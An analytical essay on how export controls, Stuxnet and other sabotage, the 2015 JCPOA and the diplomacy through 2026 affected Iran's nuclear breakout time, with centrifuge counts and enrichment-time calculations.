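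Libya, by contrast, struggled to use the equipment it had. Its scientists worked on centrifuges throughout the 1980s but produced nothing. They left some expensive equipment unopened because they feared the unstable electricity supply would damage it, and when other machines broke, nobody knew how to repair them. Export controls can't have added much delay to a programme that couldn't use what it had already bought. Kemp also accepts that Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed because of their own institutions, and that barriers to technology can make such weaknesses worse.

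Pakistan and Iran offer a rough comparison because both started from centrifuge designs that Khan had taken from Urenco. Pakistan had working centrifuges about three years after he returned, at a time when few governments controlled dual-use goods. Iran received its drawings in the late 1980s and first tested a centrifuge successfully in the late 1990s, according to The Iran Primer's *Iran's Centrifuges*. Export controls had tightened in between and probably account for some of the extra years. But Khan ran Pakistan's work himself, and Iran did not begin serious research until the late 1990s, so the controls cannot explain the whole difference.

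Iran was also slow to replace its inefficient IR-1 centrifuges. It first tested the IR-2m in 2009 but still relied on IR-1s in 2013. Its advanced machines needed materials that suppliers controlled, so shortages are a plausible reason for the delay. Politics is another, since the 2015 deal later restricted those machines as well. Whatever the cause, the delay greatly helped other governments by limiting Iran's enrichment capacity. Iran would have needed almost 55,000 IR-1s to match the capacity it had in early 2025. But it built that capacity while export controls were in force, so they had not stopped it from moving to better machines.

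The historical cases may understate the effect of export controls, because they leave out states that never started a programme. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) makes this argument about sanctions. If the threat of sanctions deters a state, researchers have no failed programme to count. The same could be true of controls that made a bomb look too slow or expensive. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) examines the whole market, combining patterns since 1945 with case studies of India, South Korea and Romania. Seven states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, when suppliers competed freely, but only two did from 1975 to 1990, after the United States and the Soviet Union had begun to restrain suppliers. Gheorghe's theory also predicts that restraint will weaken as rivalry among several great powers returns. The figures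 are consistent with controls having an effect, but security guarantees and pressure from allies changed over the same decades, and the totals are too small to separate these causes.

Export controls probably delayed nuclear programmes by years when the programmes were young and short of skills, but nobody has a reliable figure for the delay. By February 2025 Iran was well past that stage. Caves and Lincy (2025) urged tougher export controls that month in *Maximum Pressure on Iranian Arms Production*. But they wrote that Iran was already much closer to a nuclear weapon, and they saw its missiles and conventional arms as the areas vulnerable to pressure.

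Export controls have mattered somewhat more for Iran since the strikes that began in June 2025, because it may now have to replace many of its centrifuges. CSIS's *Preventing Iran's Military Reconstitution* recommends using controls to slow Iran's purchases and make them more expensive as it rebuilds its forces. If Iran can recover its stock of 60% enriched uranium, limiting it to 100 IR-6 centrifuges instead of 200 would lengthen its breakout time from about two months to about four.

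## What Stuxnet and other sabotage achieved

Like export controls, sabotage aims to lengthen breakout time by limiting the number of working centrifuges, but it can also disable machines a state already has. If the state mistakes sabotage for bad workmanship, it may also lose months looking for the fault. Outsiders find the results hard to judge because the attackers say little and the victim has reasons to play down the damage. For Stuxnet, the best-documented case, published estimates of the delay to Iran's programme range from zero to five years.

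### What Stuxnet did and how it came to light

Stuxnet was malicious software that made centrifuges at Natanz run outside safe limits while showing operators normal readings. Iran's IR-1 centrifuges often broke anyway, so engineers would naturally suspect bad parts or their own mistakes.

The United States and Israel reportedly built Stuxnet in an operation called Olympic Games. Aanonsen (2025), in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*, traces this account mainly to the journalists David Sanger and Kim Zetter, and neither government has officially confirmed it. Planning began under President George W. Bush. He reportedly disliked both supporting an Israeli air strike and continuing talks that might fail and would not reassure Israel, so he asked his staff for a third option.

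In *Stuxnet's Secret Twin*, the security consultant Ralph Langner (2013) found that an early version of Stuxnet had infected Iranian control systems as early as 2007. A later version attacked organisations in June and July 2009 and from March to May 2010, according to the security company Symantec. This version was easier to spot and spread well beyond Iran. A researcher at VirusBlokAda, a little-known anti-virus company in Belarus, announced on 12 July 2010 that the company had found it, according to the political scientist Jon Lindsay.

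That November, Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said Iran had caught the software before it did any harm. Six days later, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that it had caused problems for a "limited number" of centrifuges.

### What the inspectors counted

The main public evidence of damage comes from IAEA inspections. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) concluded that in late 2009 or early 2010 Iran replaced about 1,000 of its nearly 8,700 installed IR-1 centrifuges. *Iran's Natanz nuclear facility recovered quickly from Stuxnet cyberattack* (Warrick, 2011), in the Washington Post, reported that IAEA cameras recorded workers hauling away many crates of broken equipment.

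Most of the visible damage was in the plant's module A26, which had 18 cascades of 164 centrifuges each. The table compares that module with the number of centrifuges enriching uranium in the whole plant. Albright and colleagues compiled the figures up to August 2010 from IAEA reports. The count for November 2010 comes from IAEA (2010), and the count for February 2011 from IAEA (2011).

| Date | Cascades enriching, whole plant | Centrifuges in them | Idle or disconnected cascades in A26 |
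|---|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | 30 | 4,920 | 0 |
| 12 August 2009 | 28 | 4,592 | 0 |
| 2 November 2009 | 24 | 3,936 | 0 |
| 31 January 2010 | 23 | 3,772 | 11 |
| 24 May 2010 | 24 | 3,936 | 5 |
| 28 August 2010 | 23 | 3,772 | 6 |
| 5 November 2010 | 29 | about 4,800 | not reported |
| 20 February 2011 | 31 | about 5,150 | not reported |

The number of centrifuges enriching uranium fell by nearly a quarter between June 2009 and January 2010, but most of the drop came before the mass breakage. Only one more cascade stopped enriching between November and January. The 11 cascades that Iran disconnected in A26 had apparently been spinning empty in November, so the machines it lost there were not producing enriched uranium.

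This helps to explain why uranium output did not fall. From November 2008 to October 2009 the plant made 924 kg of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, or about 81 kg a month, according to Daily Alert's *The IAEA Report on Iran*. Albright and colleagues found that the rate rose significantly over the next three months, while the centrifuges were breaking, and then stayed high. The Cato Institute gives Iran's total as 839 kg in 2008 and 8,271 kg in 2013. Even if the 2013 figure dates from the end of that year, Iran averaged at least 130 kg a month after October 2009.

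The output figures may not reflect all the damage. Iran might have replaced broken machines first in the cascades that were enriching. During 2010 it also had to feed in proportionally more uranium to get the same output, a sign that the centrifuges were working less efficiently. The Institute for Science and International Security (2011) added that some machines in cascades counted as enriching may not have been enriching.

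The counts also do not prove that Stuxnet broke the machines. Albright and colleagues thought it possible that A26 had received a bad batch of centrifuges, but they found this odd because the plant's first module, A24, had run fairly well and a factory usually improves with practice. A bad batch would not explain why the A26 machines ran for months before failing. But they could not confirm that Natanz used the equipment Stuxnet was written to attack, so they called Stuxnet only "a reasonable explanation".

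### What would have happened without it

To estimate the delay, an analyst has to compare Iran's actual progress with the progress it would have made without Stuxnet. The data on actual progress are fairly good, but the analyst has to assume the rest, starting with how many centrifuges would have broken anyway.

Officials close to the IAEA told Albright and colleagues that normal failures could reach 10% a year. In a plant of 8,700 centrifuges, that is about 435 in six months. If Iran replaced 1,000 over six months, Stuxnet might have been responsible for some 565 of them. If all 1,000 broke within three months, the excess over normal failures would be nearly 800. But if the normal failure rate was 20%, about 870 would have failed in six months without sabotage, and Stuxnet's share would fall to about 130.

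The analyst must also assume what the broken machines would otherwise have been doing. Lost production can be counted in machine-years, one centrifuge enriching for one year, and converted into a delay:

delay = machine-years lost ÷ number of machines actually enriching

With about 3,900 machines enriching, as in most of 2010, the answer depends heavily on the alternative history:

| Without Stuxnet, Iran would have… | Machine-years lost | Delay |
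|---|---|---|
| left the 1,000 machines spinning empty | none | none |
| enriched with 1,000 more machines for six months | 500 | 7 weeks |
| enriched with 1,000 more machines for a year | 1,000 | 3 months |
| kept 30 cascades enriching from June 2009 to February 2011 | about 1,200 | 3 to 4 months |
| enriched with all 8,700 machines for a year | 4,800 | 15 months |

Only the last row comes near the delay of 18 months to two years that American officials claimed, and it holds only if Stuxnet was the sole reason that more than half the plant stood idle. That is hard to believe, because Iran was also short of materials, under sanctions and struggling with unreliable centrifuges. By August 2010 it had installed an entire third module without enriching anything in it.

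The sabotage may still have slowed the plant's growth. Iran Times noted that the number of installed centrifuges approached 9,000 and then stayed below it for a year and a half, in a hall with room for 54,000. Another Iran Times report gives the Institute's 2011 estimate that Iran had materials for 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1s and had lost about 1,000 to routine breakage and another 1,000 to Stuxnet. Subtracting the 9,000 installed and the routine losses leaves enough for 2,000 to 5,000 spares, so Stuxnet used up between a fifth and a half of the reserve. This loss could have mattered more than the lost production, but only until Iran could get more material.

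### The competing verdicts

In June 2012 the New York Times reported that Obama administration officials put the delay at 18 months to two years. The security company Kaspersky Lab had suggested five years or more. The officials' estimate deserves some weight because they can see intelligence that outsiders can't, but they never published the calculation and had an interest in describing the operation as a success. Israeli officials disagreed among themselves. Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011) reports that the departing head of Mossad said Iran might not have a weapon before 2015. The new head of military intelligence then said that Iran could produce bombs within two years.

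In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (RUSI Journal, 2013), Barzashka argued that the evidence that Stuxnet had any serious effect was circumstantial and inconclusive, mainly because the plant's performance improved every year, including the period of the supposed damage. She concluded that there had been no setback but conceded that growth might otherwise have been faster, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?*. Slower growth is also a delay, so rising output alone cannot show that Stuxnet failed to cause one. Malcolm Rifkind, who chaired the British parliament's intelligence committee, objected that Stuxnet had significantly slowed enrichment, as HuffPost UK reported in *Stuxnet Virus May Have Improved Iran's Ability To Enrich Uranium*.

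Barzashka went further and argued that Stuxnet might have helped Iran, because it taught the Iranians to protect their plants against similar attacks and because the world's belief in a major setback let them "progress quietly". The first reason is plausible, but the second fits poorly with the much tougher sanctions that the UN, the United States and the European Union imposed between 2010 and 2012.

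Lindsay, in a less dismissive 2013 article in *Security Studies*, thought that Stuxnet had produced "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate" at best. He argued more broadly that because such attacks are so complicated, they modestly help strong states against weak ones and do little for anyone else. Rebecca Slayton's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, published in *International Security*, estimates that the attack set Iran back less than three months. She thought the operation had probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, mostly because they needed detailed intelligence about the plant, but added that both sides valued the outcome at much more than they had spent.

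Langner's *To kill a centrifuge* argues that Stuxnet's attackers never meant to break many centrifuges, which would make a low count of broken machines less of a failure. It calls Stuxnet a "low-yield weapon" intended to shorten the centrifuges' lives and make engineers doubt their own competence. In 2010 Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 ready for use. Langner estimated that destroying every running machine at once would have delayed Iran by no more than two years and would have revealed the sabotage. Pakistan had lost about 4,000 centrifuges to an earthquake in 1981 and still developed nuclear weapons.

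This is convincing about the attackers' aim, but less so about the result. Langner also estimates that Stuxnet caused a two-year delay, but doesn't show how he reached that figure and accepts that the attack did not significantly reduce output. In December 2010, Langner (2010) expected the next inspection to show many more broken centrifuges than the 984 then reported. The next IAEA report instead listed more cascades enriching than at the 2009 peak.

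The public figures fit a delay of a few months much better than one of two years. Breakout time probably fell during that time, because Iran's stockpile kept growing. Iran had fewer centrifuges enriching in January 2010 than in June 2009, which would have lengthened a breakout by about 30%. But in late 2009 its stock of low-enriched uranium was approaching the amount needed for one bomb, and a breakout from that much takes only about a third as long as one from natural uranium. By February 2011, Dawn reported, Iran had enough for one or two bombs if it enriched the uranium further.

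Stuxnet may also have gained time by helping to persuade Israel not to bomb Natanz, as Bush reportedly hoped it would. If it did, its effect should be compared with that of a war in about 2009, and centrifuge counts are of little use for that comparison.

### Killings, an explosion and a power failure

Attackers killed four Iranian scientists between January 2010 and January 2012: Masoud Ali-Mohammadi, Majid Shahriari, Darioush Rezaeinejad and Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan. On the day Shahriari died, another bomb wounded Fereydoon Abbasi, who became head of Iran's atomic energy organisation a few months later. Iran and many press reports blamed Israel. In November 2020, attackers near Tehran killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's secret weapons programme before 2004.

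These killings had little obvious effect on breakout time. Of the five dead, only Ahmadi Roshan worked at Natanz, and he dealt with purchasing. The number of IR-1s operating there more than doubled between 2010 and 2013, to nearly 9,400. A working enrichment plant relies on written procedures and hundreds of trained people, so it can keep running after losing a few specialists.

The killings might have mattered more for building the bomb itself, where a few people may hold knowledge that is hard to replace. Yet the American estimate of the time needed for this work was still about a year in 2022, after Fakhrizadeh's death, the same as in 2015. Such rounded estimates would not reveal a delay of a few weeks or months, but they do not support the idea that the killings crippled Iran's ability to make a weapon. Fear may also have discouraged other scientists from joining the work, or made security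 so tight that it slowed everyone down, but nobody outside Iran can measure these effects. Israel killed scientists again in June 2025, on a larger scale.

The explosion of 2 July 2020 wrecked part of a building at Natanz where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges. An Iranian spokesman admitted that the damage could slow their development and production. The explosion did not damage the underground enrichment plant, so breakout time stayed the same in the short run. It affected later growth in capacity, but Iran partly worked around this within months by using machines it already had. The IAEA (2020) verified that on 14 November Iran had begun enriching with 174 IR-2ms in the underground plant, alongside 5,060 IR-1s. By Iran Watch's centrifuge ratings, that single cascade added about a fifth to the plant's capacity.

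On 11 April 2021 a power failure hit the underground plant. Iranian officials first reported no harm and later acknowledged damage to centrifuges, according to Zetter's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*. David Albright told her that the centrifuges were probably the target, because Iran could have restored the electricity quickly. Two intelligence officials told the New York Times that Iran would need at least nine months to restore production.

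IAEA estimates suggest a smaller loss in the first weeks. Iran's stock of enriched uranium grew by about 273 kg in the quarter that included the power failure, down from about 525 kg in the previous quarter. The shortfall of roughly 250 kg equals about six weeks of production at the earlier rate. Some of it was not lost production, because Iran was turning part of its low-enriched uranium into a smaller amount of more highly enriched material. If production stayed below the earlier rate in later months, the total delay might have been several months.

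### Whether Iran's replies cost more than the sabotage gained

Some Iranian actions that look like retaliation for Stuxnet began too early to be a response to it. Iran first enriched uranium to nearly 20% in February 2010, five months before VirusBlokAda announced the discovery of Stuxnet, and it was building the deeply buried plant at Fordow by 2009. The link between sabotage and Iranian retaliation is much stronger in 2020 and 2021.

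Within a week of Fakhrizadeh's death, parliament passed a law requiring the government to enrich uranium to 20% and, if sanctions stayed in place, to restrict inspections. Members had been working on the bill before he died, so the killing probably hastened it and silenced its opponents. Iran resumed 20% enrichment in January 2021. On 13 April, two days after the power failure, it announced that it would enrich to 60%, which the law did not require. President Hassan Rouhani called this an answer to his enemies' "malice".

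At 5,000 SWU a year, close to Iran's underground capacity at Natanz in November 2020, a breakout takes about four months from uranium enriched to 5% but only 11 days from 60%. Sabotage that destroyed half the centrifuges would double both times until Iran replaced the machines. A breakout from 5% would then take eight months, but one from 60% would still take only 22 days, so even very destructive sabotage could add only days once Iran had the more enriched stock.

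Iran did not accumulate enough 60% uranium for a bomb until the summer of 2022, so the warning time took more than a year to shrink this much. Iran might also have gone to 60% without the power failure. The United States had left the nuclear deal in 2018, Iran had been expanding enrichment since 2019, and talks on restoring the deal had opened five days before the attack, which gave Iran a reason to seek more bargaining power. If the sabotage only brought the decision forward by a few months, it was not responsible for most of the lost warning time. If it caused the decision, it reduced warning time by far more than it added. The attack probably played some part in the decision, given its timing and that Iran went beyond its own law.

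Iran also moved sensitive work to places that were harder to reach. After the July 2020 explosion, it began building a new centrifuge assembly hall inside a mountain near Natanz and moved advanced machines from an above-ground pilot plant to the underground plant. These moves made sabotage and bombing more difficult, so other governments could do less with any warning they got, though the moves did not directly shorten breakout time.

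The restrictions on inspectors reduced the warning of a breakout. Iran gave the IAEA only eight days' notice of them in February 2021 (IAEA, 2021). In June, an attack on a centrifuge-parts workshop at Karaj destroyed one IAEA camera and damaged another. Iran removed the rest, suggested that the attackers might have exploited the cameras, and did not let the agency replace them until December. The attack may have slowed production at Karaj, but for months inspectors could not see how many parts Iran was making.

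The Insider puts Iran's production capacity at 1,500 to 2,000 centrifuges a year. At that rate, in about three months Iran could make the few hundred IR-6s needed for a secret plant fed with uranium enriched to 60%. Before February 2021, inspectors would have had a good chance of noticing that so many centrifuges were missing, but after that nobody outside Iran was counting them.

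## The 2015 Iran deal: how it lengthened breakout time and how the gain was lost

The 2015 agreement with Iran (the JCPOA) lengthened the country's breakout time far more than sabotage had. When its limits took effect on 16 January 2016, the official American estimate rose from two or three months to about a year. It stayed there until mid-2019, then fell to a week or two by 2025. Iran also learned to make and install better centrifuges in those years, so the same limits would probably result in a shorter breakout time today.

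### What each limit did

In early 2015 Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges installed and was enriching uranium with roughly 9,000 of them. Under the deal it kept 6,104, all IR-1s, and for ten years could enrich with only 5,060 of those, according to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*. Iran put the rest, including about 1,000 of the more powerful IR-2ms, into monitored storage. The cap lengthened breakout time by reducing the number of machines Iran could use, and the IR-1 requirement stopped it from making up the loss with better models.

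The deal also capped Iran's stock at 300 kg of uranium enriched to no more than 3.67%, for 15 years. Iran had held about 10,000 kg, so it had to give up 97%. Alan Kuperman, a professor at the University of Texas, warned in the New York Times that Iran might keep large amounts in solid form and turn them back into gas within weeks. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* answered that Iran had never possessed 10,000 kg of enriched gas, so the figure had to include solid forms. The final text did cover every chemical form, and Iran shipped most of the excess to Russia in December 2015. The cap lengthened breakout time by increasing the enrichment work Iran would still have to do.

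The deal limited research to keep Iran from having a much better centrifuge ready for mass production when the other limits expired. The research limits did not affect breakout time in 2016. *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (Institute for Science and International Security, 2016) reproduces the confidential plan that Iran gave the IAEA. Under this plan, for eight and a half years Iran could test its two most advanced models, the IR-6 and IR-8, only singly or in groups of up to about 20. It also had to mix the enriched uranium from these tests back with the tails, so that none of it added to the stock.

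The redesign of the Arak reactor affected the plutonium route instead. Brookings estimated that the original design could produce one or two weapons' worth of plutonium a year. Iran could have built up the spent fuel openly, as it could enriched uranium, and would then have needed only to extract the plutonium after deciding to make a bomb. Under the deal, Iran removed the reactor's core and agreed to rebuild the reactor to a design that would produce far less plutonium, to send the spent fuel abroad and to do no reprocessing for 15 years. These steps did not lengthen the uranium breakout time, but without them the plutonium route might eventually have become faster.

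### How two or three months became a year

Matthew Sharp's essay *Coming Up Short* uses round numbers to show how the limits on centrifuges and uranium stock worked together. To make 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium, Iran would need about 1,000 kg of uranium enriched to 3.67% and 1,000 SWU of further enrichment. Before the deal, it had several times that much 3.67% uranium, so it needed only the further enrichment. With a stock of 300 kg, it would first have to make another 700 kg from natural uranium. At 4.7 SWU per kilogram, that adds about 3,300 SWU.

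The table divides this work by the number of centrifuges, counting each IR-1 as 1 SWU a year.

| | Work remaining | IR-1s enriching | Enrichment time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | 1,000 SWU | 9,000 | 1.3 months |
| With only the limit on machines | 1,000 SWU | 5,060 | 2.4 months |
| With only the limit on stock | 4,300 SWU | 9,000 | 5.7 months |
| With both limits | 4,300 SWU | 5,060 | 10.2 months |

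The deal's limit on Iran's stock of enriched uranium more than quadrupled breakout time, while the limit on centrifuges, which got most of the attention in Washington, nearly doubled it. Together, the two limits multiplied breakout time by nearly eight.

The official estimates are longer than the times in the table because they allow for reconfiguring the plant and for losses. The 300 kg cap also applied to uranium hexafluoride, which contains only about 200 kg of uranium, and using that figure adds about a month to the last row. However, Iran would have put its stored machines back into use during a breakout, which would shorten the time. Sharp assumes that it would add two cascades of IR-1s a month, which gives nine months of enrichment, and that reconfiguration would bring the total closer to a year. "About a year" was therefore a fair description of breakout time under the deal, provided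 Iran reinstalled only its oldest machines.

### The case for seven or eight months

Heinonen and Henderson, writing for the Washington Institute shortly before the final deal, thought the real breakout time might be seven or eight months. They based this on Salehi's remark about the IR-1, which they took to mean that each machine could deliver 1.3 SWU a year instead of 1. At that rating, the ten months in the table's last row fall to just under eight. The official one-year estimate would fall less, to nine or ten months, because it includes time for reconfiguration, which better machines don't shorten.

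That rating had a weak basis. Brookings added that Iran had no reason to run its machines below their true capacity before the deal, because it wanted a large stock of enriched uranium as quickly as possible to present other governments with a fait accompli.

Heinonen and Henderson were also concerned about the pilot plant at Natanz. Its cascades could supply 1,300 to 1,700 SWU a year, enough to cut breakout time to eight months if Iran kept them running. The final deal addressed this concern by restricting research there to small groups of machines that accumulated no enriched uranium.

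The stored IR-2ms were a more serious problem. The Institute for Science and International Security accepted the official 12-month estimate only on the assumption that Iran left them in storage. It thought Iran would probably use them in a breakout, which would then take seven months. At 4 SWU each, 1,000 IR-2ms would raise the permitted plant's capacity by about 80%.

Kuperman made a broader version of this objection, calling it "laughable" to assume that Iran would break out with 5,060 centrifuges while thousands more sat in storage. Brookings agreed that Iran would use the stored machines but replied that installing them would take a long time. In its fastest two years, from November 2011 to November 2013, Iran had installed about 11,000 machines, roughly 460 a month. At that pace it would need more than two years to reinstall 13,000, and inspectors could hardly miss the work.

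This is a good answer about the IR-1s, because reinstalling them at 460 a month would shorten the ten months in the table only to about eight. It is much weaker against the Institute's version of the objection, because Iran could install 1,000 IR-2ms in a little over two months at the same pace. Inspectors would still have noticed, so the IR-2ms would have shortened the breakout without making it harder to detect.

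Kuperman wanted Iran to destroy its stored centrifuges. Brookings thought this would be a mistake, because Iran would then have demanded factories to make spare parts, and legitimate production would have made it easier to hide illegal production for a secret plant. The deal instead let Iran draw replacements from storage and make new IR-1 centrifuges only if its spares fell to 500.

Even the lowest of these estimates was more than twice the two to three months Iran needed before the deal. Seven months would have been ample for an air strike, but even twelve was too short for new sanctions to work.

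### What the expiry dates would have changed

The limit of 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges was due to expire in January 2026, ten years after the deal took effect. The limits on the size and enrichment of the uranium stock were to run until January 2031, and monitoring of Iran's centrifuge production was to last 20 years. The Obama administration promised a one-year breakout time only for the first ten years.

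Under its confidential plan, Iran would install 2,500 to 3,500 IR-2ms or IR-4s, another advanced model, in years 11 to 13 and retire its IR-1s, with the number of new machines depending on their performance. Either 3,500 machines at 3.6 SWU a year or 2,500 at 5 SWU would provide about 12,500 SWU a year, two and a half times what the deal allowed at first. The Institute estimated that breakout time would then be four months, down from the six months it had expected before seeing the plan. Dividing the 4,300 SWU given above by this capacity also gives just over four months.

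The Arms Control Association wrote that the limits in those years would keep Iran's enrichment capacity the same, but the plan describes capacity growing at a roughly steady rate from the start of year 11. The Institute placed year 13 in 2029, but counting from January 2016, that year would have ended in January 2029.

Once the cap on its stock of low-enriched uranium expired in 2031, Iran could have accumulated enough to skip the first part of the enrichment. A plant with a capacity of 12,500 SWU a year would then need about a month to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, even if Iran had added no more centrifuges since year 13.

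Critics regarded this as the deal's central flaw because Iran would again have a short breakout time, but with a modern industry that other governments had accepted and with most sanctions gone. The Institute also objected that the public could not read the plan, which it needed to judge the deal. The Associated Press revealed the plan's contents only in July 2016. A later Washington Institute proposal for a replacement deal would ban all enrichment research, including computer simulations and work at universities, for a longer period.

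Defenders replied that the deal had never aimed to make a breakout impossible. The Arms Control Association said the goal was to make it harder and less attractive, and noted that inspectors would keep monitoring Iran after the main limits expired. The critics' own estimate also supports the defenders' case, because four months in 2029 would have been longer than the two to three months Iran needed in 2015. But defenders could not show that the time would lead to anything better. If Iran's leaders still wanted the option of a bomb in 2031, the deal would have postponed the problem by 15 years, with no guarantee of an agreement to replace it.

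Iran's breakout time had fallen to days by June 2025, seven months before the deal's limit on centrifuges was due to expire, so the expiry dates cannot explain the drop.

### How the estimate fell from a year to days

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Three months earlier, his director of national intelligence had publicly assessed that Iran was complying, as Acton recalls in *The Latest Iran Deal Ignores the Lessons of the Past* (2026). Iran stayed within the main limits for another year. In July 2019 it exceeded the 300 kg cap and then began enriching above 3.67%.

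| Date | Estimated breakout time | Main change since the previous estimate |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 to mid-2019 | about 12 months | the deal's limits were in force |
| Mid-2020 | 3 to 6 months | stock: Iran had enough low-enriched uranium for a bomb |
| August 2022 | a few weeks | enrichment level: Iran had its first bomb's worth of 60% uranium |
| September 2023 | 12 days | stock and machines: more 60% uranium and more advanced centrifuges |
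| July 2024 | 1 to 2 weeks | stock: enough 60% uranium for several bombs |
| May 2025 | under 1 week to 2 weeks | machines: about 43,800 SWU a year in operation |

These figures come from officials and analysts whose assumptions differed, so small differences between rows mean little. The last row combines the Defense Intelligence Agency's estimate with the longer one that other American officials gave.

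To separate the effects, suppose Iran had kept only its 5,060 IR-1s. When its stock passed 1,000 kg of uranium enriched to 3.67%, the enrichment time would have fallen from ten months to 2.4 months. With enough uranium at 60%, it would have fallen to 11 days. Increasing capacity to 43,800 SWU a year would then have cut it to about one day in theory.

The larger stock cut the warning time by almost eight months, the higher enrichment level by two months, and all the new centrifuges by only about ten days. But the centrifuges also sped up production of the 60% uranium and would have let Iran follow a first bomb with several more. They also gave its engineers experience they would keep even if Iran lost the stock.

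Iran described the expansion of its nuclear programme as a response to the American withdrawal and offered to return to the old terms, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Negotiating On Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026). The timing of the first steps supports that account. The account explains less about the enrichment to 60% from April 2021, which may also have been a response to sabotage or an attempt to gain bargaining power.

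Critics can fairly say that the deal let Iran keep testing the IR-6 centrifuge, which it later used to enrich uranium to 60%. But under the deal Iran could test them only in small groups, and it installed full cascades of the new machines only after it had stopped observing the limits. Stanford CDDRL's *The JCPOA was flawed, but it bought time* seems right. The deal kept breakout time near a year for about three and a half years, and it ended early because the United States left and Iran then broke its terms.

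### The return of UN sanctions

The UN Security Council had lifted its sanctions as part of the deal, but kept a procedure for restoring them, known as snapback. If any participant complained of serious violations, the sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted. A permanent member such as Russia could therefore veto a resolution to continue the relief, but could not use its veto to stop the sanctions from returning.

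The procedure was due to lapse on 18 October 2025. That summer Britain, France and Germany offered to extend the deadline by six months if Iran let inspectors back, accounted for its uranium enriched to 60% and resumed talks with the United States. They saw too little progress and started the 30-day countdown on 28 August. On 19 September the Council declined to keep the sanctions lifted, and a week later it rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay.

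Six resolutions from 2006 to 2010 came back into force on the night of 27 September. They require Iran to suspend all enrichment, and they restrict its trade in nuclear, missile and conventional military goods. Iran, Russia and China say the procedure was invalid and do not recognise the result.

The UN demand for zero enrichment did not affect the uranium Iran already had, though on paper it is stricter than the JCPOA, which allowed 5,060 centrifuges. The trade restrictions might slow Iran's rebuilding of its centrifuge plants, but only if its main trading partners apply them, and two of the most important reject them. The sanctions were more useful as a concession to offer in a new deal.

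### Why the old limits would now give less time

The Carnegie Endowment (2021) warned that a return to the letter of the JCPOA would not restore the original level of confidence. Sharp and Nate Swanson, a former US official who worked on Iran, later wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that by June 2025 Iran's best centrifuges were roughly six times as efficient as those of 2015, and that Iran could install them faster. Their article appeared on 11 May 2026, and QOSHE reposted it as *Can Trump Get a New Nuclear Deal With Iran?* (2026).

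*Coming Up Short* compares two possible deals. In one, Iran returns to the JCPOA's limits, with 5,000 SWU of old machines and 300 kg of low-enriched uranium. It then breaks out and installs six cascades a month, the pace the IAEA observed in 2025, using machines rated at 6 SWU each. The machines installed in the first month have more capacity than all the old ones combined. Iran accumulates the 1,000 kg of feed it needs in just over three months instead of seven, and the whole breakout takes four to five months.

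The stricter deal removes every centrifuge and all the enriched uranium, but it adds only about two months to breakout time, for a total of six to seven months. Iran would start with nothing but would soon have a larger plant than the JCPOA ever allowed. Negotiators cannot offset this faster rebuilding by tightening the same limits, because those limits are already at zero.

The table applies Sharp's method to other combinations of machine type and installation rate, to separate the effect of better machines from that of faster installation. It counts only enrichment time, not reconfiguration, so its figures are somewhat shorter than the totals above.

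| New machines installed during the breakout | JCPOA limits restored | No centrifuges and no stock |
|---|---|---|
| Two cascades a month at 1 SWU per machine, as in 2015 | 8 months | 21 months |
| One cascade a month at 6 SWU per machine | 7 months | 12 months |
| Two cascades a month at 6 SWU per machine | 5 months | 9 months |
| Six cascades a month at 6 SWU per machine | 4 months | 5 months |

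If negotiators had achieved a zero-enrichment deal in 2015, Iran would have needed nearly two years to break out. Better centrifuges alone would cut that to nine months, and installing them faster would cut it to five.

Sharp calls the model a cartoon and acknowledges that its weakest assumption is that Iran has enough centrifuges ready to install. Nobody outside Iran knows how many stored machines remain or of what kind, and bombing has damaged the factories that make them. Shortages of raw materials could also slow production. Sharp argues that a government would have to be very sure of these limits on Iran's supply of centrifuges before basing a nuclear deal on them.

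The warning time under the stricter deal depends heavily on this assumption. To install six cascades a month for five months, Iran would need about 5,000 advanced centrifuges. The Insider estimates Iran's production at 1,500 to 2,000 a year, which would supply at most about 800 in that time. The other 4,000 or more would have to come from storage and have survived the war. Without them, Iran could install about one cascade a month, and a zero-enrichment deal would give about a year of warning, roughly the same as the JCPOA.

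So the stored machines could shorten breakout time by about seven months. That makes an agreement to find and destroy them more valuable than it would have been in 2015, when the machines in storage were mostly IR-1s and inspectors knew where they were. Sharp suggests adding such a provision and restoring inspections of centrifuge production, but had seen neither among the terms leaked from the 2026 talks.

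Sharp and Swanson also want a new deal to cover work on the bomb itself. Lawyers, Guns & Money doubts that this is possible, because checking such work is outside the IAEA's remit and would require a separate body of weapons specialists. The countries that employ these specialists would be reluctant to share what they know. If that is right, any new deal, like the 2015 one, will have to rely mainly on limits on uranium and centrifuges.

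### The Islamabad memorandum and the talks since

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire on 8 April and then mediated the Islamabad memorandum, which Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed on 17 June. The memorandum declared an end to the war and gave the two sides 60 days, with a possible extension, to negotiate a final deal.

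Two of the 14 paragraphs in Iran Watch's *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) set out nuclear terms. Iran repeated that it would not acquire nuclear weapons and agreed to keep its programme at the "current status quo" during the talks. Iran and the United States would settle what to do with the enriched uranium, and at a minimum Iran would dilute it on site under IAEA supervision. They would also "discuss the issue of enrichment". In return, the United States would end all its sanctions on an agreed schedule as part of the final deal, and UN sanctions would also end.

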